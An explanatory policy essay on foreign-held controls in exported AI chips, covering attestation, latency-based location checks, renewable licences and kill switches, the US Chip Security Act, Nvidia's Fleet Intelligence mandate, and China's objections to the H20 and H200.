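# Importing states' objections to foreign-held controls on AI chips

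## What a foreign party can see or do through an AI chip

AI chips are processors designed to train and run AI models. American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and data centres around the world use them. Recent chips can send a signed statement about their identity and software to a computer in another country, and the time a reply takes to arrive roughly indicates where the chip is. Researchers have also proposed chips that a party abroad could slow down or stop. Many US policymakers want at least the location function because it would help them catch smugglers who move restricted chips into China.

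An importing state is a country whose data centres run on AI chips designed or licensed abroad. The exporting state is the country whose law governs the sale, in practice mostly the United States. A foreign-held control is any function of a chip that a government or company outside the importing state can read, change or trigger. Such controls affect digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to run its digital systems under its own law without another state's permission. The size of the effect depends on what the function does and who holds the cryptographic keys for it.

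Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses an example from the researcher Erich Grunewald to show how an outside party could check the location of Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. A server at a known place, such as Singapore, sends a chip a short message. The chip returns a reply that proves its identity, and whoever runs the server measures the delay. If the reply is quick enough, the chip cannot be in China. The Malaysian operator may own the building and all the chips, but someone else runs the server and decides which replies to accept. Nvidia has begun to make a version of this check compulsory. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance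 push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

### How a chip proves its identity

The proof rests on a pair of matched keys. The private key produces signatures and stays secret. The public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. With such a pair, a chip can prove what it is to a stranger in four steps:

1. At manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own private key, which should never leave the device. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
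2. The verifier, the party that will judge the evidence, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip measures the firmware it is running, combines the result with the challenge, and signs the whole with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the firmware measurements with a list of approved values.

The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as new, because a reply recorded last month would not contain today's number. Engineers call the signed statement an attestation. Checking it requires a verification key, and whoever vouches for that key decides which chips count as genuine.

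In the system that Nvidia offers its customers, a small program on the data centre's own servers collects the measurements, which the chip signs with certificates that trace back to Nvidia. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass assures an importing state that the chip matches Nvidia's reference values, but the state relies on Nvidia's word about what the approved firmware does.

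The service attests only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, but does not attest it. Attestation therefore excludes a good part of the chips that importers already own and run. The hardware does not seem to be the obstacle, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports a rudimentary location-checking prototype on H100s.

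Firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls such things as its clock speed and power draw, needs a different key. A maker that wants to prevent others from replacing the firmware signs every version with a firmware signing key, which it keeps secret. The chip stores the matching public key in permanent hardware, uses it to check the signature on new code, and rejects code that fails the check. The chip therefore accepts code that an outsider has signed, whereas in attestation the chip signs and an outsider checks the signature.

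### How a chip's reply reveals its location

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sent its challenge, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond on each leg, so the chip is within 200 km of the server. In general:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km and cannot be in China.

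Real signals travel through bending cables and equipment that adds delay, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls the round-trip time one-sided evidence, because a machine's operator can slow a reply but nobody can make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is near, while a slow one is weak evidence that it is far away. The paper also shows that the bound depends heavily on where the servers are. It could place a recent B200 within 79 km because suitable servers were close by, but the bound for an older V100 was 298 km because its nearest reliable server was farther away.

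Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one, because each server's measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a refinement in which the verifier uses past measurements from each server to estimate the most probable location. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than five hundred of these "landmark" servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

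Published figures for the accuracy of location checks vary. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a US bill to require the checks, gives about 50 miles (80 km). Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which also argues for the bill, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km) and says this is enough to identify the country almost every time. The smallest figure, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It is reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from a Tech Times account of CSET's work. Even a method accurate to 32 km cannot reliably distinguish, for example, a chip in central Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, which is less than 30 km away in a part of Malaysia crowded with data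 centres.

CSET's researchers nonetheless favoured timing. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote their report, explained the reasoning to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers compared five kinds of method: physical inspection, inspection by mail, inspection by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning as well as timing. Only physical inspection and timing met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspectors never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise still called timing's limitations serious.

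Location verification cannot show who is using a chip, so it does little against remote rental. If a company in Shanghai rents computing time in Johor, the chips stay where they are and still answer location checks on time. The method also depends on the chip's private key staying secret, which physical access to the chip can put at risk. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and in small-scale tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* takes a similar approach and acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker than those of a cryptographic identity. But its method does not need the vendor to vouch for anything, which an importing state might value more than export regulators do.

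How much a location check reveals depends partly on its design. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip. Such a device could send the timing signal itself, work out its own position and give the foreign party only a verifiable statement that it is in a permitted area. With Nvidia's method, Nvidia has the location estimate from the start, because the method relies on the delay in communicating with Nvidia's own servers (PC Gamer, *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, drawing on a Reuters report).

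### Four powers, from reading to switching off

**Reading telemetry** is the mildest power a foreign party can have, and it exists in products today. Telemetry is the data a machine sends out about its own condition. Nvidia's software reports on temperature, power, utilisation, memory errors and the links between chips, and sends the readings to a portal that Nvidia hosts. When Nvidia announced the software in 2025, it said that installation was optional and that the software could not change a chip's settings. It has also published the source code of the program that runs on customers' machines, so operators can check what it collects. Reading this data doesn't require a key to the chip, but access depends on Nvidia, which hosts the portal, and on the operator, who installs the program. The readings do not include the models or data on the chips, but utilisation and power figures from thousands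 of chips would probably show when a large training run starts and stops. Readings gathered across a country give a fair picture of its computing capacity, and they are stored abroad.

**Judging compliance** means deciding from the evidence whether a chip is genuine, runs approved firmware and is in the right place. Nvidia has this power today because it vouches for the verification keys and runs the verification service. Its checks of identity and firmware are an established product, and location checks came later. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes software that estimates where chips are from their readings and communication delays. Giving a government this role is still a proposal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency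 that runs export controls, periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark server.

A chip that fails a check keeps running, and people decide how to respond, perhaps by investigating or by refusing to sell the operator any more chips. The check becomes more intrusive if the chip acts on the result automatically. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing, which limits what a chip does inside or outside set boundaries, alongside methods that only track the chip.

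**Refusing a renewable licence** would let the foreign party slow or stop the chip. A renewable licence is a signed permission that names a chip and sets a limit, either a date or an amount of computation. The chip checks the signature and runs normally until it reaches the limit, then slows down or stops unless a new licence has arrived. This is still a proposal for AI chips, so nobody yet holds a signing key that could idle a country's data centres. The vendor or the exporting state might hold the key, or several parties could share the power through a threshold signature, which is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders take part.

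A licence differs from other controls because the party that issues it can stop the chips by doing nothing. Suppose that every licence in an importing state lasts 90 days and the exporting state stops renewing them. Every chip will stop within 90 days, without anyone sending a command or breaking into anything. Disconnecting the data centre from the internet does not help, because the chip needs a renewal message to keep running. The length of the licence is therefore the longest notice that the importer can count on, so a scheme with one-year licences is much milder than one with weekly licences, even if the hardware is identical.

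The hardware for such schemes is not ready but may not be very far off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a secure processor beside an AI chip, both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. For a version that only attests to location, it estimates one or two years of development and another year to mass-produce the devices and fit them to existing chips. It adds that chips that can be governed remotely might not need to be located at all. In one version of the design, an attempt to tamper with the enclosure would make the chip destroy itself. This would happen without an order from a foreign official, but an importing state would still want to know how often the tamper sensor goes off by mistake.

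**Remote disable**, often called a kill switch, is the power to stop or slow a chip from a distance by sending it a command. A backdoor is a hidden or undisclosed way into a device, whereas a vendor could disclose a kill switch openly. Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", the company said in a statement covered by Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), which also noted that some pundits and policymakers had suggested them for exported chips. Nvidia objects to both because, it says, any such mechanism gives hackers a way in. If Nvidia's denial is right, remote disable for its chips exists only in proposals, and no one can currently use it.

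American legislation would not require a kill switch either. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A vendor could still choose to build one, or a later law could require one, without conflicting with that passage.

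### Why the firmware signing key matters most

The differences between these powers depend on the chip's firmware, which the holder of the signing key can change. A chip accepts any code that carries a valid signature, whether it is a security fix or a restriction. Since firmware governs clock speed and power, a new version could cut the chip to a tenth of its speed or prevent it from starting without a licence. A function that only reported the chip's location could, after an update, also switch the chip off whenever it was outside a permitted area, without any change to the hardware or the importer's contract.

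Some of the evidence for this comes from advocates of location checks, who argue that the checks would be easy to add. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the communication hardware. A former Intel firmware engineer named Petrie told the magazine that the work would be modest. The Center for AI Safety also cites as an advantage that a software update is enough. The advocates are probably right about this, but if an update can give chips already installed abroad a function their buyers did not order, buyers have reason to ask what else an update could add.

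Attestation detects firmware that the vendor did not approve, so it is a good defence against thieves and saboteurs. But a restrictive update from the vendor would pass attestation, because it would carry the vendor's signature and match the vendor's reference values.

The holder of the signing key can authorise a firmware update, but in an ordinary data centre the operator decides when to install it. An operator who distrusts a version can stay on the old one, for a long time if the data centre is isolated, but will go without security fixes. Refusing is harder if the vendor also judges compliance. Nvidia's integrity checks are meant to confirm that a chip's configuration is up to date as well as untampered, so a neocloud that must pass such a check to keep buying chips could not easily refuse an update.

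Chip designers could reduce the problem by building some limits into the circuitry, which updates cannot change, or by making chips that load new firmware only if the importing state has also signed it. Without such measures, an assurance that a chip cannot be switched off from abroad applies only to its current firmware.

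## The American case for keeping the controls in American hands

A buyer of American AI chips has to trust the vendor about what the next firmware update will do. Once a chip has left the country, the US government also has to trust server makers, resellers and data-centre operators to tell it where the chip is, and any of these companies could have sold it on to China.

American politicians appeal to sovereignty as readily as importing states do. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that only "the sovereignty and security of this country" is indispensable. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, told the same hearing on 3 December 2026 that she had not come across any American who would let the Chinese military use American AI against the United States. The argument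 is that a country that designs a technology with military uses is entitled to know where it goes, and that an honest buyer loses little by proving its honesty.

### The evidence of smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the witness that day. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He had never acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had good commercial reasons to deny the smuggling, so his admission is strong evidence that it happens.

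The scale of chip smuggling is unclear. The Center for AI Safety cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. The criminal cases that Reuters described in December 2025 concerned a little over $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The estimate is at least thirty times larger, but the criminal cases cover only smugglers who were caught.

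Huang told the senators that the smuggling happens far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Other companies build Nvidia's chips into computers, which then pass through several hands before they reach a data centre. Nvidia has tried to prevent smuggling largely through paperwork and visits. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written evidence, describes a global team that evaluates potential sales, carries out due diligence and looks for warning signs.

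The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, shows how such a defence can fail. Nvidia sent people to check its shipments. The chips usually arrive inside computers that stay in their boxes for weeks or months. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, and sales stopped in June 2025.

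Nobody has yet proved that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating, and the Justice Department has its own inquiry. Warren accused him of misleading the public earlier, when Nvidia said it had no evidence of diversion. He replied that he had believed what he said.

Even if Megaspeed turns out to be innocent, the case shows that an inspector sees only what the host chooses to show. Nvidia could stop further sales, but that did not affect the chips it had already delivered. A compulsory location check would have helped somewhat. At first it could not have distinguished a boxed chip from a stolen one, because a boxed chip has no power and cannot respond to a server. But an operator whose chips had not responded for six months would have been expected to explain why.

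### Why Washington would not let the buyer run the check

A verifier chosen by the data-centre operator, or a government agency that ran the checks itself and was eager to attract data centres, could hide the diversion of chips. It could vouch for false verification keys, so that an ordinary server in Johor responded in place of chips that had gone to Shenzhen. It could also misreport the delays it measured, or fail to report that some chips had stopped responding. American officials who received only a list of passes could not detect any of this.

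The argument does not require that any importing government has done this or plans to. An operator can make money from diversion, a host government may not want to lose a large investor, and the United States could not detect the deception from outside. This gives Washington a good reason to reject a verifier that answers only to the buyer, but a weaker reason to insist on an American one, since a jointly appointed verifier would also be hard for the buyer to corrupt.

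The Megaspeed affair also makes it harder to leave the controls to Nvidia, which earns money on every chip it sells. The Center for AI Safety quotes David Sacks, as the White House's AI czar, saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". Scott asked at the hearing whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Huang concedes in his statement that no company can stop smuggling alone and asks for a partnership with the government. American policy therefore seems to be moving towards a control that Nvidia operates and the government supervises. An importing state that had been willing to trust Nvidia would then have to consider whether to trust the American government as well.

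### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main attempt to put this into law is the Chip Security Act. On 5 May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was about to propose a law to verify the location of AI chips after their sale. He became a cosponsor of the Act when it was introduced later that month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

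Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the central passage of the committee's text. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It must also use techniques that are feasible at the time of enactment, so this passage would be a poor basis for demanding hardware that nobody has yet built.

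The phrase about transfers within a foreign country matters to importers because the American requirement would apply even if one Malaysian company sold its chips to another and the chips never left Malaysia.

The definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware and hardware, but also physical measures outside the chip, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. The Center for AI Safety describes an earlier text of the bill that also allowed a company with American headquarters to certify that it kept secure control of the chips. The Act could therefore lead to a location check on every chip or to a yearly audit visit, and an importing state cannot tell from the text which to expect.

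Rehman, a blogger who has no legal training and supports stricter rules, thinks the bill is too weak. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. The bill's wording is only "periodic". Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, which is longer than the one in the May 2025 version. The criticism about notice seems right, and Megaspeed's unopened boxes illustrate it. If Washington took inspection seriously as an alternative to location checks, importers would probably have to admit American auditors with little warning, which some might like even less than the location checks.

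The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering adding to the defence bill.

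On the day of Huang's testimony, Scott first signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that called this endorsement significant because members of his committee want the measures in the defence bill. As of that day, the Act was still a proposal and negotiators had not settled the defence bill's final text.

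### How Nvidia's optional tool became compulsory

In August 2025, after China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chip, the company published a statement that the Center for AI Safety often quotes: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center also quotes Nvidia's distinction between hardware backdoors and software features "controlled by the user". Nvidia objected to mechanisms that somebody else could trigger, but not to software that the customer chose to run.

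In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software to check a chip's location. Installation would be optional, and the software would be available first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's announcement that month presented it as an opt-in way to monitor the health of a fleet of chips and did not mention smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* pointed out that Nvidia had opposed a hardware tracking device, then developed software that did the same job. Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026 and again promoted it as a way to find faults and idle machines.

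Fleet Intelligence took on a new purpose on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". The tool had been largely opt-in until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Nvidia also promised in the announcement to apply new US rules on remote access to chips worldwide and to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

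Nvidia was under great pressure at the time.

The new requirement does not contradict what Nvidia said in August 2025. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it is not a kill switch, and customers know it is there. But the distinction Nvidia drew then depended on the user controlling the software, and a neocloud that must run it has much less control than one that chose to. Importers have seen a voluntary maintenance tool become a condition of export compliance in about a year, without a new law requiring it.

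### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who receives it

The program that operators install sends a description of each machine, followed by regular measurements. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the items and explains why the company wants each one. The explanations mostly concern maintenance, but several items would also help someone enforce export rules.

| Item collected | Nvidia's stated reason | What an export auditor could learn from it |
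|---|---|---|
| Serial number of each chip | Warranty claims, returns and inventory | Whether a chip in the sales records is still in the fleet |
| Public internet address | Auditing and tracing outside access | Roughly where the machine connects to the internet |
| Firmware version | Finding known faults and missing updates | Whether the operator has installed a particular update |
| Time of last start-up | Measuring uptime and spotting frequent restarts | Whether the machine has been off, for example during a move |
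| Chip memory in use | Planning capacity and sending alerts | Whether the chip is doing any work |

All of this goes to Nvidia's portal, but it is less clear what BIS receives. Nvidia says the tool "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This suggests that the customer hands over the evidence when BIS asks, and Nvidia announced no direct feed to BIS.

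The software already has a feature that would suit such an audit. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a customer can download an inventory of its chips that carries Nvidia's digital signature. Anyone with Nvidia's public key can confirm that the service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. The documentation recommends these reports for audits and regulatory compliance, although it does not name BIS. In an audit, the neocloud would probably download its signed inventory and send it to BIS, which would check the signature and compare the serial numbers with export records.

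The signature prevents the customer from deleting a missing chip from the list, which is the kind of cheating that worries Washington. It cannot show that the list is complete, because a machine without the program installed never appears on it. BIS would still need sales records to notice that such a machine was missing. The customer has to trust Nvidia's key and service. Nvidia does not enter the signatures in a public log, where outsiders could see every report it had signed, and maintains that the check is sound without one. That is true for tampering, but a log would help a customer or its government discover whether Nvidia had signed two conflicting reports about the same fleet.

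On 30 November, Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement, list the chip models it covers, or name a penalty for neoclouds that refuse. It also did not say whether the requirement applies to chips that customers already own or only to new orders. The choice of models matters because the tool cannot attest the older Hopper chips. Nvidia puts coverage so far at over 100,000 chips, which may be fewer than the estimated 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024.

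The requirement also treats companies differently by nationality. As Nvidia worded it, a Malaysian neocloud in Johor must run the tool, but an American neocloud next door does not have to. This may be because Washington can reach the American company through US courts. Still, the Malaysian company has the same chips and must compete with a company that has fewer obligations.

### Objections from American industry

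Some of the opposition to built-in controls comes from the companies that would have to supply them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade groups wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any law required it. They also pointed out that many data centres are air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks, so their chips could not respond to a remote server.

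Foster gave a different account of what Nvidia thought. On 12 November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had privately accepted that the measures were possible. They put nothing in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and there is no document to check his account against. But Nvidia's announcement eighteen days later made his account easy to believe, since a company would be unlikely to make customers use a location-verification tool if it thought verification was infeasible.

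Supporters of the Act had always considered this objection a delaying tactic. The Center for AI Safety argues that the trade groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work. It says the bill allows audits and certifications instead for air-gapped sites. This deals with the legal difficulty, but some of the most secretive data centres would go back to the inspections that failed with Megaspeed.

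The security objection is more serious. Any function that lets an outsider query or command a chip gives attackers a target, and a flaw in it would affect every chip of that model, including those in American data centres. Critics compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private messages. Security experts warned that criminals could exploit that access too, and the government abandoned the chip.

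The Center replies that a location check cannot read anyone's data and would use channels that chips already have for attestation. Software experts whom Reuters consulted also thought Nvidia could add the check without weakening its products. These answers are convincing for a check that only measures delay. They would not cover a renewable licence or a remote disable, because an attacker who stole the signing key could shut down data centres in many countries at once.

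On privacy, the Center stresses that location data would go to companies, which would alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure an American who fears government surveillance, but it is less reassuring to a foreign buyer, for whom Nvidia is also an outside party subject to American law. Nvidia now describes its own tool as a source of evidence for BIS audits.

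The remaining objection is that controls may lead foreign customers to buy elsewhere. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, warned that tracking requirements could make American chip companies less competitive. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to pass a defence bill without chip provisions to avoid harming the industry (Tiahrt, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). Huang raises the same concern on strategic grounds. The first principle in his written statement is that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and controls that drove buyers away would defeat that aim.

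Supporters of the Act reply that the realistic alternative is worse for buyers. If Washington cannot tell where chips go, it will block sales to whole regions where smuggling is likely, and those regions will turn to Chinese suppliers. Verification would let Washington allow more sales to customers it can check. The argument is reasonable, but buyers benefit only if the United States relaxes its restrictions in return, and nothing in the passage Rehman quotes obliges it to.

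There is little evidence yet of how buyers will react. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the latest rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and added another layer of compliance for honest customers. Yet he said that if Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval for chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". He sells American hardware, so his willingness is unsurprising. A government choosing suppliers for the next decade may decide differently, especially once China can make enough chips to export in quantity, which the Center says it cannot do now.

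## China: refusing chips that a foreign party might control

American export controls are meant to keep the most capable AI chips out of China, but the US government has let Nvidia sell weaker or older ones there, so China is also an importing state. The Chinese government has refused many of these chips, partly on the ground that a foreign party might control them. It also has a commercial reason to refuse them, because it wants companies such as Huawei to make the chips that Chinese data centres use.

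### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced while visiting Beijing. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025).

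Several events in those two weeks had given Chinese officials reasons for suspicion. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates a warning that the Ministry of State Security posted on 21 July. The ministry said that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into some chips, devices and software, and could use them to switch on cameras and microphones or to collect data. It suggested Chinese chips for the most secret posts. In the same week, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told the Commerce Department and other agencies to explore location verification for advanced chips. Two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had also said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after that.

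In its statement, the CAC asserted that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It added that US lawmakers want exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

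The statement cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant articles as 56, 44 and 64 respectively, each of which lets officials summon a company when they discover a significant risk. Article 56 concerns companies that operate networks, and Article 64 concerns companies that process personal information. Neither fits Nvidia well, because it sells hardware that other companies run. Article 64 also lets officials order an audit by an outside professional body, which could have provided independent evidence, but the CAC did not mention an audit.

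A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the fine for failing to fix a security defect in a product is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to Nvidia. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies also became wary of Micron. The CAC did not open such a review when it summoned Nvidia, but Geopolitechs described one as likely if Congress kept pushing location verification.

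Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a remote way to access or control them. In August it published the broader "no kill switches" statement. Supporting material probably could not have satisfied the CAC, because documents cannot easily show that a chip lacks a function, and Nvidia could use its firmware signing key to add the function later.

### What the regulator alleged and what it showed

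The claim about US lawmakers is true, because the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. American supporters of location checks say much the same about tracking technology, which makes that claim plausible.

Researchers had proposed remote shutdown, but their proposals are not evidence that Nvidia had developed it, and the CAC did not name the experts who supposedly revealed that it had. Even if Nvidia had mastered both technologies, the CAC's statement gives no evidence that the H20 contains either of them.

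Nvidia had sold H20s in China before the US blocked sales in April 2025, so the regulator or Chinese laboratories could have taken one apart, recorded its network traffic and examined its firmware. Xinhua's official English report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), does not mention a test, a specific vulnerability or an incident. China does not appear to have published a technical finding about the H20 since then. It also did not publish details of the alleged problems with Micron's products in 2023.

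The CAC's silence doesn't prove that the H20 has no backdoor, because a government may keep such a finding secret to protect its methods. But if the CAC had found a working backdoor, it would have had a strong reason to publish the finding, which would have damaged Nvidia in every other country as well. Most likely, the CAC had found no backdoor and acted on what American politicians and researchers were saying in public.

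State media then took up the case. *China’s State Media Questions Security of Nvidia H20 Chips* (Cygnus, 2025) reports that on 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article describing how a backdoor in the H20 could allow remote access or shutdown. The article also complained that the chip was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* (The Standard). Only the first of the three complaints is about security, and the other two would hardly have mattered to a writer who was sure that Washington could switch the chip off.

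### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

After the summons, officials pressured companies in private, and the CAC did not announce a public ban. The pressure is known from news reports. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for work related to government or national security. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told the largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. According to the newspaper, officials had by then concluded from a comparison that Chinese AI chips were as good as those Nvidia could legally sell in China.

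The government went further that autumn. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) cites two people who told Reuters that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese-made AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. The order affected AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia. Global Trade Alert's trade-barrier database entry *China* (2025) lists the order as in force with no end date.

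### The H200: approved in Washington, delayed in Beijing

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which had been Nvidia's most powerful chip until late 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the rule that put this into effect on 13 January. BIS would consider applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. An applicant has to show that:

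1. the exports will not reduce the global chip-making capacity available to US customers;
2. the Chinese buyer has adopted export compliance procedures, including screening of its customers;
3. an independent third party has tested the product in the United States to verify its performance and security.

None of these conditions requires a location check or a way to stop the chip. But the second subjects Chinese companies to American rules, because a cloud provider such as Alibaba would have to vet the businesses that rent its chips in a way that satisfies the US government.

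The third condition matters to anyone worried about backdoors. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, a chip bound for Shanghai goes first to the United States, which also charges a 25 per cent tariff on it. The tests presumably assure Washington that the chip is what the licence describes. But to a Chinese security official, they also send the chip through the country with the strongest motive to tamper with it. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

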